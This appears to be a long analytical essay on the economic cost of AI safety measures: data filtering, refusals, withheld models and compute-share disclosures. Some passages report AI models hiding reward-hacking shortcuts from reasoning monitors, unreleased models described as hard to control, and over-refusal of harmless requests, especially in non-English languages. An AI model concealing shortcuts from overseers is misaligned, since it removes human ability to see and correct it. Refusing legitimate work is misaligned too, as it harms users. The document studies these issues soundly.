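One way to price a delay is to estimate how much less the model would have cost to train later. On Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. A developer that finishes a model and then waits two weeks could have started two weeks later and used about 6.6 percent less compute. On a $50 million training run, the productive loss is about $3.3 million, though their full range gives anything from zero to $7 million.

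Users also go without the model for those two weeks. If V covers a fixed period, such as a year, the developer delivers less in that period, and the missing weeks count as an allocative loss.

### Expensive treatment for a few tasks

A safety measure that multiplies the cost of a task by ten would be ruinous if a developer applied it to everything, because it would add 900 percent to the bill. Applied to 1 percent of tasks, it adds far less:

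0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09

The overhead is 9 percent. In general, it is f × (m − 1), where f is the share of tasks that get the treatment and m is the cost of a task with the treatment divided by its cost without it. The same formula applies to best-of-n sampling. A treatment that makes one task in a thousand cost 100 times as much adds about 10 percent to the total cost.

This assumes that all tasks normally use the same amount of compute. The increase depends on the riskiest tasks' share of total compute, so if the riskiest 1 percent are long jobs that use 5 percent of the compute, the tenfold treatment adds 45 percent to the total.

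The developer also has to find the risky tasks. Suppose 100 out of every 100,000 tasks are dangerous, and a detector catches 95 of them but also flags 2 percent of the harmless ones, or 1,998 tasks. If every flagged task costs ten times as much to run, the total cost rises by about 19 percent, and false alarms account for more than 95 percent of the increase. With a quarter as many false alarms, the increase would be about 5 percent. Spending on a better detector can therefore save more than spending on a cheaper treatment for flagged tasks.

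Selective use is less safe than treating every task, because five dangerous tasks still get only the ordinary treatment. The rest of the 900 percent is waste only if those five misses hardly matter. The false alarms also create an allocative problem if the treatment is slow or makes answers worse, because people whose harmless work resembles dangerous work will get poorer service.

### When the loss falls on some users more than others

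Safety training can have the same effect across languages. Yoon and colleagues defined "safety cost" as the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on which a judge preferred the answer from a model edited to remove its refusals. They measured it in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

These win rates are a poor measure of the size of the loss. In English, the judge preferred the edited Gemma-3 only 17.5 percent of the time, perhaps partly because the editing itself did some damage. The differences between languages are more informative. The table shows how many percentage points higher the edited model's win rate was in the other five languages, on average, than in English. The last column includes only pairs of answers of similar length, in case the judge preferred longer ones.

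| Model | Gap, all answers | Gap, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues write that non-English users "consistently" bear a higher cost. Their averages support this for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, but the gap is almost zero for Llama-3.3 and reversed for Qwen3. They attribute the Qwen3 result to safety training that does not take effect outside English. But that training reduced unsafe answers by 72 percentage points in English and by 65 to 72 points in the other languages, so this difference looks too small to explain much of the result.

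The evidence of an uneven loss is strong for Gemma-3. Safety training reduced unsafe answers by 76 to 79 points in every language, but it reduced helpfulness much more outside English. This gap shrank from 19.3 to 6.2 points on ordinary prompts that did not sound dangerous, so the extra loss falls mainly on people who ask harmless questions about sensitive subjects in languages other than English.

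Refusals explain most of the pattern on the hardest set of prompts but not on the other two sets. When both versions answered, the judge's most common reason for preferring one was that it gave more usable or complete information. A developer that counted only refusals would miss this loss.

We can classify a loss that differs between languages by treating helpfulness in each language as a separate capability. Suppose 80 percent of a model's users write in English and 20 percent in Thai. If safety training lowers helpfulness by 1 point in English and 16 points in Thai, the average loss is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4 points. Only 1 point is common to both languages and resembles a uniform overhead. The other 3 points come from the additional 15-point loss for Thai users (0.2 × 15) and reflect a change in the capability mix, even if the developer intended to treat everyone alike.

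Yoon and colleagues argue that much of the loss they measured is an avoidable side effect of training methods designed mainly around English. If a better method would restore the answers in Thai at the same safety level and for the same money, the loss is waste. But restoring them may require paying for Thai-speaking raters and new safety examples. In that case the developer has saved money by giving Thai speakers a weaker product, and whether the saving was worth it depends on how much the lost answers were worth to those speakers.

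## Safety measures that change which capabilities are built

A developer can also leave an ability out on purpose. The most thorough way is to remove the relevant text before pretraining, so that the model never learns the subject. Rathi and Radford measured the tradeoffs of this method, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous abilities.

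They based their definition of medicine mostly on what medical exams cover. Symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and neurology counted as medicine, while public health, psychiatry and non-medical genetics did not. Of the subjects they wanted to keep, biology was the most at risk because it is the closest to medicine.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Earlier filters mostly judged whole documents, but about 77 percent of the educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used for training contained at least one medical token. An article about growing vegetables indoors, for example, may mention salmonella in a single sentence. A document filter has to keep that sentence or discard the whole article, but a token filter can remove a few words and keep the rest.

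Their method has five steps:

1. Find out how an existing model represents medicine. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable topic. In Google's Gemma 2 9B they found 600 usable medical features.
2. Label a sample of text. A token counts as medical if at least two of those features respond to it strongly. The label then spreads to neighbouring tokens that trigger any of the features, so that it covers all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
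3. Train a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It reads text in both directions, because only the context shows whether "virus" refers to a disease or to malicious software.
4. Run the classifier over the whole training text. Using the 9-billion-parameter model for this would have been far too expensive.
5. Train the new model without letting it learn to predict the flagged tokens. In the milder version, loss masking, the model still reads those tokens as context. In the stricter version, removal, a blank marker replaces them.

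At the largest model size, 1.8 billion parameters, removal produced a more than 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medicine, while document filtering produced only about a 30-fold slowdown.

The 7,000-fold figure is rough because it corresponds to an unfiltered model smaller than any in the series. The compute for models trained this way grows with roughly the square of their size, so an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute would have about 22 million parameters, while the smallest model in the series has 61 million. The exam results are easier to interpret. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Those trained with token filtering answered common health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one listed bullying and social media among the causes of botulism.

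Outside medicine, token filtering slightly lowered the largest models' biology scores, but they showed no noticeable decline in the other sciences or the humanities. Their answers to everyday instructions also got very slightly worse, although that result comes from a single run.

### Which losses the filter had to cause

The loss in medicine is the intended change in the capability mix, and its value depends on who needed the medical answers.

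The classifier's cost is overhead. Rathi and Radford describe it only as a small fraction of pretraining compute, but its size allows an estimate. Running a model over a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it. The classifier consists of two networks with 224 million parameters each, one for each reading direction, so running it over the training text of the 1.8-billion-parameter model takes about 8 percent as much compute as training that model:

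(1/3) × (448 million / 1,816 million) ≈ 0.08

For a model with 100 billion parameters, the same classifier would add only about 0.15 percent. Training the two networks took more compute than running them once, but a developer can reuse them for later models.

Document filtering also caused waste, because it weakened biology more than token filtering did for the same loss of medicine. The finer token filter cost no more to run, since both filters used the same pair of networks. A developer that chose the document filter would therefore pay the same amount for a model that was equally weak in medicine but weaker in biology. It could have built a model that weak in biology for less with the token filter, and the waste is the difference in cost.

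The document filter does more damage because it discards so much harmless text. It flagged 18 percent of documents, but only half the tokens in them were medical. If those documents were of average length, the filter discarded about 9 percent of the training text for no benefit. Poor classification doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the document classifier was more accurate at its task than the token classifier was at labelling tokens.

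Some of the waste appeared only after further training. Rathi and Radford trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered the ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, which would have made it a worse product for people with no interest in medicine.

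The small loss in biology that remains under token filtering is harder to classify. Some of it may be unavoidable, because the same sentences teach both subjects. But better classifiers made better filters even when each removed exactly 20 percent of the tokens, so part of this loss may also be waste that a future classifier could avoid. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by flagging more text, but the most aggressive filters made models worse in every area. When Rathi and Radford started the filter 40 percent of the way through training, it was roughly ten times less effective.

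These results may not carry over to frontier models. The filter grew more effective as models got larger, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses, or from a search tool. Medicine is also easier to filter than weapons knowledge in one respect, because it is a large subject with established exams. A developer worried about weapons has to remove a much smaller body of knowledge that is mixed in with ordinary biology and chemistry.

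### Filtering text about biological threats

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came closer to the real problem in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. They measured that knowledge with harmless questions about topics a weapon-maker would also need to understand, such as virology and genetic engineering.

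The filter has two stages. The first checks every document against a list of suspicious terms, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. About 91 percent of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and pass without further checks. The second stage runs a small classifier on the rest to determine which to discard. A developer can skip the classifier and discard everything the word list flags, which takes less compute but removes more harmless text.

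O'Brien and colleagues tried both options in the main part of pretraining and in a final stage that used more specialised text. The table gives average percentage scores on two formats of biothreat question and on four general tests.

| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Biothreat knowledge | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7 | 56.1 |
| Word list | Word list | 29.9 | 55.5 |
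| Word list | Word list and classifier | 30.4 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 30.5 | 57.4 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 31.0 | 56.2 |

All the models trained on the same number of tokens, with some text repeated for the filtered models to make up the total, so only the filter required extra compute. This came to 0.83 percent of training compute with the classifier in both stages and 0.61 percent with the classifier only in the final stage. Preparing the filter took about 70 percent of the larger figure, mostly to generate examples for training the classifier. Running it over the text took only about 0.25 percent of training compute, so a developer that reused the filter would need much less extra compute the next time.

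Using the classifier in the final stage nearly halved the share of documents removed there, from 9.4 to 5.0 percent. As with a second check on blocked answers, the developer accepts a little more overhead to lose fewer harmless abilities. The safest reading of the table is that filtering did no visible harm to general ability. The scores seem to show that the classifier helped, and even that filtering improved the model, but there was only one model for each combination of filters, and about 95 percent of the best model's gain over the unfiltered one came from a single test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

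The filtered models also kept some of the knowledge, scoring between 34 and 37 percent on the multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25. The unfiltered model was not strong, because the team stopped training it once it could answer half of the standard biothreat questions.

A developer could suppress the same knowledge after training instead of filtering the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filters with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. The two methods did about equally well on direct questions. But circuit breaking wore off quickly when the team trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia text, while the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on biothreat papers. Filtering therefore provides more safety for a company that publishes its model's weights,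 so the extra cost isn't waste. A company that keeps its weights private has less use for the added durability.

Filtering works less well when the dangerous information is in the prompt. The filtered models could answer biothreat questions when given the relevant abstract. This also offers a way to reduce the allocative loss, because a company could connect the model to a library of the missing papers for trusted researchers. Rathi and Radford suggest training the removed material back into a second version of the model for vetted users. They expect this to take fairly few resources for the developer but still require many from an attacker.

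O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works against dangers that depend on precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not against tendencies such as toxicity. Removing bad examples of such tendencies has sometimes made models easier to attack.

### Selective reduction in released models

Anthropic has reported trying to weaken one kind of ability in a model it sells. In its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, the company wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity capabilities during training. It described them as less advanced than those of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model with limited release. The announcement gives no method, cost or measured effect.

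The results are consistent with a selective reduction. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the model's safety documentation, thezvi judged Opus 4.7's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, although its overall capabilities had improved. But the same pattern would appear if the new training had done little to improve hacking skills. To tell which explanation is right, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the reduction, and it has not published such a comparison.

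Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, is a clearer case. According to SecurityWeek, it finds software vulnerabilities nearly as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, but is much worse at turning them into working attacks. Anthropic said this was deliberate and attributed it to not training the model directly on offensive tasks. That explanation is plausible. Opus 5 is cheaper than Anthropic's top models, so we would expect it to be somewhat weaker, but a generally weaker model would probably have fallen behind at finding vulnerabilities too.

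Leaving out a kind of training takes no extra resources and saves the compute that training would have used. The productive loss is therefore close to zero, and the allocative loss is the value of the missing skill minus the value of the compute saved.

Leaving out cybersecurity training only limits hacking skill so far, though, because some of that skill comes with general programming ability. Anthropic wrote that another model, Claude Sonnet 5, was not optimised for cybersecurity and that any such skill probably emerged from its general capabilities. A developer that wants less hacking skill than that has to actively remove some, which may also weaken the model's ordinary programming.

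A company may leave out a kind of training because it is dangerous or because few customers would pay for it, and the resulting models would look the same. Only an omission made for safety belongs in the alignment tax, because if demand were too low, the baseline model would have lacked the skill anyway.

### Refusals

A model that refuses to discuss virology may still contain a great deal of knowledge about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for example, describes two products with identical weights, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes certain safeguards for vetted people and organisations.

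What users can get is a better measure of the capability mix than what the weights can do, because the productive loss depends on the capabilities actually delivered, and an answer the model always withholds has no value to the person who asked. By this measure, Fable's safeguards give its customers a weaker mix. If the mix were measured by what the weights can do, the safeguards would leave it unchanged, and the entire loss they cause would be productive.

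Under this choice, when a developer pays to teach a model virology and then withholds that knowledge from everyone, the teaching is a productive loss, because the developer could have delivered the same product without it. The table uses the earlier invented case, in which the baseline model is worth $180 million and costs $100 million. Its figures, in millions of dollars, assume that a filter can remove virology cleanly and that the safeguards behind the refusals cost $1 million.

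| Treatment of virology | Value delivered | Minimum cost | Spending | Productive loss | Allocative loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered out before training | 174 | 98 | 98 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Learned, then refused to everyone | 174 | 98 | 101 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Learned, then refused to all but vetted users | 179 | 100 | 101 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Refusing virology to everyone is the worst option here because it costs $3 million more than filtering for the same product and is probably less safe. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards, can release knowledge that a filter would have kept out of the model. Most of the people who value virology are professionals who could pass the checks for vetted access. They account for $5 million of the $6 million it is worth in the table, so serving them justifies the cost of teaching the subject.

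In practice, safeguards also block requests they were not meant to block. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers stop some harmless or borderline requests, and says it chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking than its predecessors. CyberScoop reported that when Fable 5 launched, the company described its safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal". Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, so a better method could have avoided some of the earlier ones, though Anthropic may not have known how at the time.

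When a model blocks a request, another model can sometimes answer it. CyberScoop concluded that users would still get impressive help if Fable 5 passed all its cybersecurity and biology questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The loss would then be the difference in quality between the two models' answers, which may be larger for hard questions than for easy ones.

Test results therefore depend on whether the safeguards are switched on. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 without safeguards is somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of its cybersecurity tests, but that the two perform about equally with safeguards. Testing only the model without safeguards would show an improvement that most customers never received.

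### Trained models kept from release

A developer can also finish a model and then withhold it from general release. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview because of the large increase in its capabilities, and instead gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hold back stronger models than the ones they sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who described the unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff disagree about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use or to stop training new ones. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson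 said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

The article relies on anonymous sources and does not price any of these models, so it cannot show how large the loss is. But whether a developer withholds a trained model or never trains it greatly affects how the loss divides between productive and allocative. Suppose a new model would be worth $180 million to customers and cost $70 million to train and $30 million to run. The older model that customers would otherwise keep using is worth $90 million to them and costs $30 million to run, and the developer has already paid for its training. The table again uses millions of dollars and excludes compute for internal use.

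| Decision | Value delivered | Minimum cost | Spending | Productive loss | Allocative loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't train the new model | 90 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Train it and leave it unused | 90 | 30 | 100 | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Train it and use it only internally, for work worth 50 | 140 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Customers get the same older model in all three cases. If nobody uses the new one, its entire training cost is a productive loss, and the developer would have done much better to decide earlier. If the developer's own staff use it, they count as users, and the training cost is part of the cost of producing a different mix. In this example, internal use is still worse than not training the model, because it provides $50 million of value but training costs $70 million.

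An unreleased model can be very valuable for internal use. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased model can also help with safety research, and Anthropic planned to use what it learned from Mythos Preview when releasing later models and designing their safeguards. That part of the training spending is a joint cost of research and safety.

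However, the three decisions are not equally safe. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. A developer that keeps a model internal may avoid misuse by customers but still has to control the model.

Withholding may also be temporary or partial. If the developer releases the new model six months later, it recovers much of the $70 million, and the loss is mainly the cost of the delay. The developer can also sell some of what the model does without selling access to the model itself. Anthropic does this with Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan customers' code for vulnerabilities and suggest fixes. It is available to every customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan, including those who could not get direct access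 to the model.

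## What compute accounts and development budgets reveal

To split the loss at a real company into productive and allocative parts, we would need to know how much it spent and how much of that went to safety. AI developers publish little about either. Most of the available figures are shares of compute, and almost all of them use different denominators.

### Published shares

Anthropic released the most specific figure in September 2026. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposed that the public track how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. Anthropic included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

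EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic left out research that improves capability and safety together, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers. The company called the estimate conservative for those reasons. It added that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't directly measure its overall safety effort.

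Anthropic published a second figure of about 12 percent, which two news outlets interpret differently. 凤凰网 describes it as safety's share of the research that AI systems carry out. EconoTimes describes it, probably wrongly, as the share of all research and development compute that goes to AI-driven research.

One week is also a short period for measuring a company whose largest jobs run only some of the time. If a laboratory normally uses 100 units of research compute a week, 6 of them on safety, and then starts a training run that uses another 50, its safety share falls to 4 percent even though the safety team's work hasn't changed.

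Anthropic's share registration of October 2026 describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" shared by its researchers, model training, customers and internal work, so there is no separate stock of safety chips for an outsider to count. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes that passage and calculates from the company's 2026 accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If the whole 73 percent were research and development, and the week in July were typical, safety research would take a little over 4 percent of Anthropic's compute spending.

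Outsiders have estimates of OpenAI's total compute but no figure for how much of it goes to safety. Epoch AI estimates that the company's research, training and inference together accounted for about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Denain and Wu's estimate for 2024 divides the company's research and development compute by stage rather than by purpose.

### Promises and proposals

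In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. It set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to do the work. Both left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote at the time that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Jeremy Kahn's (2024) Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, cited people familiar with the team who said that it had never received anything close to 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

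Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the promised compute would soon have been a small share of the company's total, because the pledge referred to a fixed stock. If a company's compute triples every year, a fifth of what it had in 2023 is less than 1 percent of what it has three years later. The pledge also did not specify how much the team should get in any one year.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2024) calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

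| Figure | Share | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety research, July 2026 | about 6% | One week's compute for AI research and development |
| Anthropic's paying customers, 2026 | at most 27% | Spending on compute |
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, over four years |
| Bengio and colleagues' call, 2024 | at least 33% | AI research and development budgets |

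Anthropic's 6 percent can't be compared directly with the third that Bengio and colleagues recommend. Their third covers salaries as well as chips, and ethical use as well as safety, while Anthropic's figure excludes everything that also helps capability. Anthropic may well fall short of a third on any reasonable definition, but the gap can't be calculated from these figures.

### Why a share measures neither loss

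A budget share measures what a developer put in. The productive loss also depends on the minimum cost of the capabilities the developer delivered, and the allocative loss depends on what it would have built otherwise. The accounts don't record that minimum cost or the alternative.

Suppose, using invented figures, that four developers could each have spent $94 million to build a model worth $180 million if they had ignored safety. Three each spend another $6 million on safety, and the fourth leaves out a kind of training instead.

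| Safety measure | Safety share of spending | Productive loss | Of which waste | Allocative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, with no cheaper way to be as safe | 6% | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor that a $1 million one could replace | 6% | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Cheapest possible filter, which removes abilities worth 10 | 6% | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Training left out, which removes abilities worth 10 and saves 4 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 6 |

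The first three developers would publish the same share, even though one has no waste, another wastes most of its safety budget, and the one with the filter has no productive loss. The fourth could truthfully report spending nothing on safety, although safety cost it $6 million.

The safety share of a company's compute can also fall while its safeguards improve. Other things being equal, this would have happened when Anthropic replaced its classifiers with better ones that needed far less extra compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that uses hardly any compute. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to assess whether the conversation was harmful. The model reuses the intermediate results from processing the conversation, so it needs to process only that instruction and generate a few words of output. On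 Claude Fable 5, the check flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. A company could add this check to every conversation without visibly changing its safety share.

Compute shares leave out people as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of research borrowed from Ryan Greenblatt:

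software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here can be human or AI. If safety takes 6 percent of the compute and no labour, capability research proceeds at 0.94^0.45, or about 97 percent, of its former speed. If safety also takes a fifth of the labour, the figure is 0.94^0.45 × 0.8^0.55, or about 86 percent, so the slowdown is about five times as large with the same compute share. The exponents are rough, and Tadepalli chose the model to explain why research at Anthropic sped up, not to estimate how much safety work slows it. But any model in which research speed depends on labour would give a larger slowdown when safety takes labour as well as compute.

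Accounts also value chips at what the company paid for them. According to Gan, Anthropic's filing states that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity. If a chip-hour costs the company $2 but a waiting customer would have paid $5, the company gives up $5 by using that hour for safety testing, while its accounts show $2. The minimum cost in the formula for the productive loss should use the $5, so even a perfect record of safety spending could understate that loss by more than half.

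### Spending that serves both aims

Much of the work that makes a model safe also makes it useful, so accountants have to decide how to classify its cost. Economists face the same problem with sheep, which produce both wool and mutton. A farmer can say what the flock costs, but can't say what the wool costs without adopting a rule for dividing the total between the two products.

Suppose a developer has a $100 million research and development budget. It spends $6 million on work that helps only safety, $74 million on work that helps only capability, and $20 million on an RLHF run that rewards both helpfulness and harmlessness. A run that rewarded only helpfulness would have cost $18 million, and one that rewarded only harmlessness would have cost $6 million.

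| Rule for the $20 million run | Charged to safety ($ million) | Safety share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| All to capability | 0 | 6% |
| Extra cost of adding harmlessness (20 − 18) | 2 | 8% |
| In proportion to the cost of separate runs (20 × 6/24) | 5 | 11% |
| Half each | 10 | 16% |
| All to safety | 20 | 26% |

The developer could report any share from 6 to 26 percent without changing its code, depending on which accounting rule it chose. Several of these rules are defensible because they measure different things.

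The best of these for measuring the alignment tax is the extra cost of adding harmlessness, because a developer that ignored safety would still have paid for the helpfulness run. That $2 million is the productive loss from the run, provided that the combined run makes the model just as helpful as the helpfulness run alone would. If the combined run makes the model refuse some harmless requests, the lost answers are a change in the mix of what the model produces, and their value can't be calculated by dividing up the $20 million.

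If a developer would have paid for the harmlessness run anyway, making the model helpful too adds $14 million, which leaves $6 million for safety instead of $2 million. The two extra costs, $2 million for safety and $14 million for helpfulness, account for $16 million of the $20 million total. The developer needs the other $4 million for either aim and would save it only by giving up both. Charging all of it to capability is right for measuring the tax, but that depends on the choice of baseline, which can't be determined from the receipts.

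The extra-cost rule also requires estimating the $18 million, the price of a run that never took place. Anthropic avoided this by leaving mixed-purpose work out of its safety share, as in the table's first row. This makes its 6 percent easier to calculate, but the figure can fall when safety work becomes better integrated. If a developer moved its safety training into pretraining, as Tice and colleagues did with their artificial documents, that work might disappear from the safety figure.

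### Rules designed for slowing AI down

In November 2026, several researchers proposed rules for classifying a company's compute. They wanted to slow frontier AI development, or at least to make a promise to slow down believable. Their rules are better suited to that purpose than to measuring the cost of safety.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argued that companies should report regularly how they use their compute and that outside auditors should check the reports. A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out a procedure:

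1. The company logs every job with its chip-hours, its owner, and the code, data or model involved.
2. AI systems and people sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, after converting the different kinds of chip to a common unit. The company also estimates how many chips are idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of a random sample of projects classed as non-capability work.
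4. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

Gan notes that outsiders can detect and count compute, and that cloud providers can see whether a job is training or inference, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. Dean and Larsen settle doubtful cases by counting any compute that improves capability as capability compute, even when it also improves safety. Under this rule, the RLHF run would count entirely as capability work.

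Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, explain the reasoning behind such a rule. A limit on capability work should slow progress even if companies relabel their projects to escape it, and experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project. They note that the simplest rule with these properties would class everything an AI company does as capability work, but they exempt some activities so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety and people outside the companies keep access to the models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss something that speeds up AI.

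That preference makes sense for a speed limit. If a company could pass off its main training runs as safety research, the limit would have no effect, whereas misclassifying an interpretability project does little harm. But it biases an estimate of safety spending downward. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, and much safety work, such as reading transcripts or designing tests, takes little compute but a lot of skilled time.

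The non-capability figure isn't a reliable minimum for safety spending either, because Westover and Sheffield also exempt narrow product development. For example, a company could raise the figure by spending more on the design of its chat window.

The published sample of projects has a similar bias. Dean and Larsen suggest describing about 30 non-capability projects, chosen in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capability work, the sample would include at least one such project about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^30), though a reader would still have to recognise it. But the sample excludes projects filed under capability, so it would not reveal any safety work that the company had put there.

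### An error as large as the safety share

Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a disclosure:

| Use of compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer traffic later used for training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Non-capability research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

This company uses 68 percent of its compute for research and development. Non-capability research takes 4 of those 68 percentage points, or about 6 percent of research and development compute. That share matches Anthropic's figure if all of the non-capability research is safety research. Adding the classifiers would double the company's safety compute.

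Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if the company tried hard to mislead the auditor. Whether such an audit could measure safety spending depends on what the 6 percent is a percentage of:

- If it means 6 percent of all compute, the error is 6 points, which is larger than the whole of non-capability research.
- If it means 6 percent of the capability work, it is 0.06 × 64, or about 3.8 points, roughly the size of non-capability research.
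- If it applied separately to each line, the error on non-capability research would be only about a quarter of a point.

The last reading is the least likely, because Dean and Larsen worry about capability work disguised as something else, and there is far more capability work to disguise. Under either of the other readings, an auditor could confirm that capability research takes roughly 60 or 70 percent of compute but could not tell whether safety research takes 1 percent or 7. An audit that is accurate enough to enforce a limit on capability work can therefore still be too imprecise to measure the alignment tax.

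### Costs that no account records

Some safety measures consist of not doing something, so they leave no compute job to classify. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed its shortcuts openly much less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, since people rely on that reasoning to see what the model is doing.

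If such a penalty would have made the reasoning shorter or the answers better, Google gives up that improvement in every model it trains. It makes no payment for this, and the chips run ordinary training, so an auditor who checked every job in the log would find no safety spending.

In the blog version of the compute proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say that slowing AI development requires either using fewer inputs or adopting a safeguard that makes the inputs less productive. Their example of such a safeguard is avoiding "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers that people can't read instead of in words. If neuralese would make equally capable models cheaper to train or run, a developer that avoids it incurs a productive loss.

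The productive loss could be much larger than the recorded spending on safety. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on research and development, including $60 million (6 percent) on safety, and rejects as unsafe a method that would have cut the compute needed for its capability work by a sixth. It then spends $940 million on work that could have cost about $783 million. The unrecorded loss of about $157 million is more than two and a half times its safety budget.

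Nobody knows whether the real figure is close to that. Developers have less experience with methods they avoid, so even they may have only a vague idea of what the rejected method would save. The figure also affects how much of the loss is productive and how much is allocative. If the method would have made new abilities possible at a price the company would pay, rejecting it mainly changes the mix of abilities the company develops.

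Delay is also hard to identify from compute accounts. When Anthropic postponed a pretraining run to improve security, the chips reserved for it may have done other useful work, in which case the log would show them in use. If they sat unused, they would appear as idle compute, along with spare machines, broken machines and new equipment not yet in use.

### Lessons from steel mills

Economists who study environmental rules have tried to estimate how much of the cost lies outside the accounts. They compare a factory's total cost with the environmental cost it reports:

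total cost = a + b × reported environmental cost + effects of output, wages and other prices

If b is 1, each reported dollar adds one dollar to total cost, and the accounts are accurate. If b is greater than 1, some of the cost is in other accounts. For instance, a mill that switches to a cleaner fuel may pay more for fuel without reporting any environmental spending. If b is less than 1, the spending also saves money elsewhere, or the factory has labelled as environmental some spending it would have made anyway.

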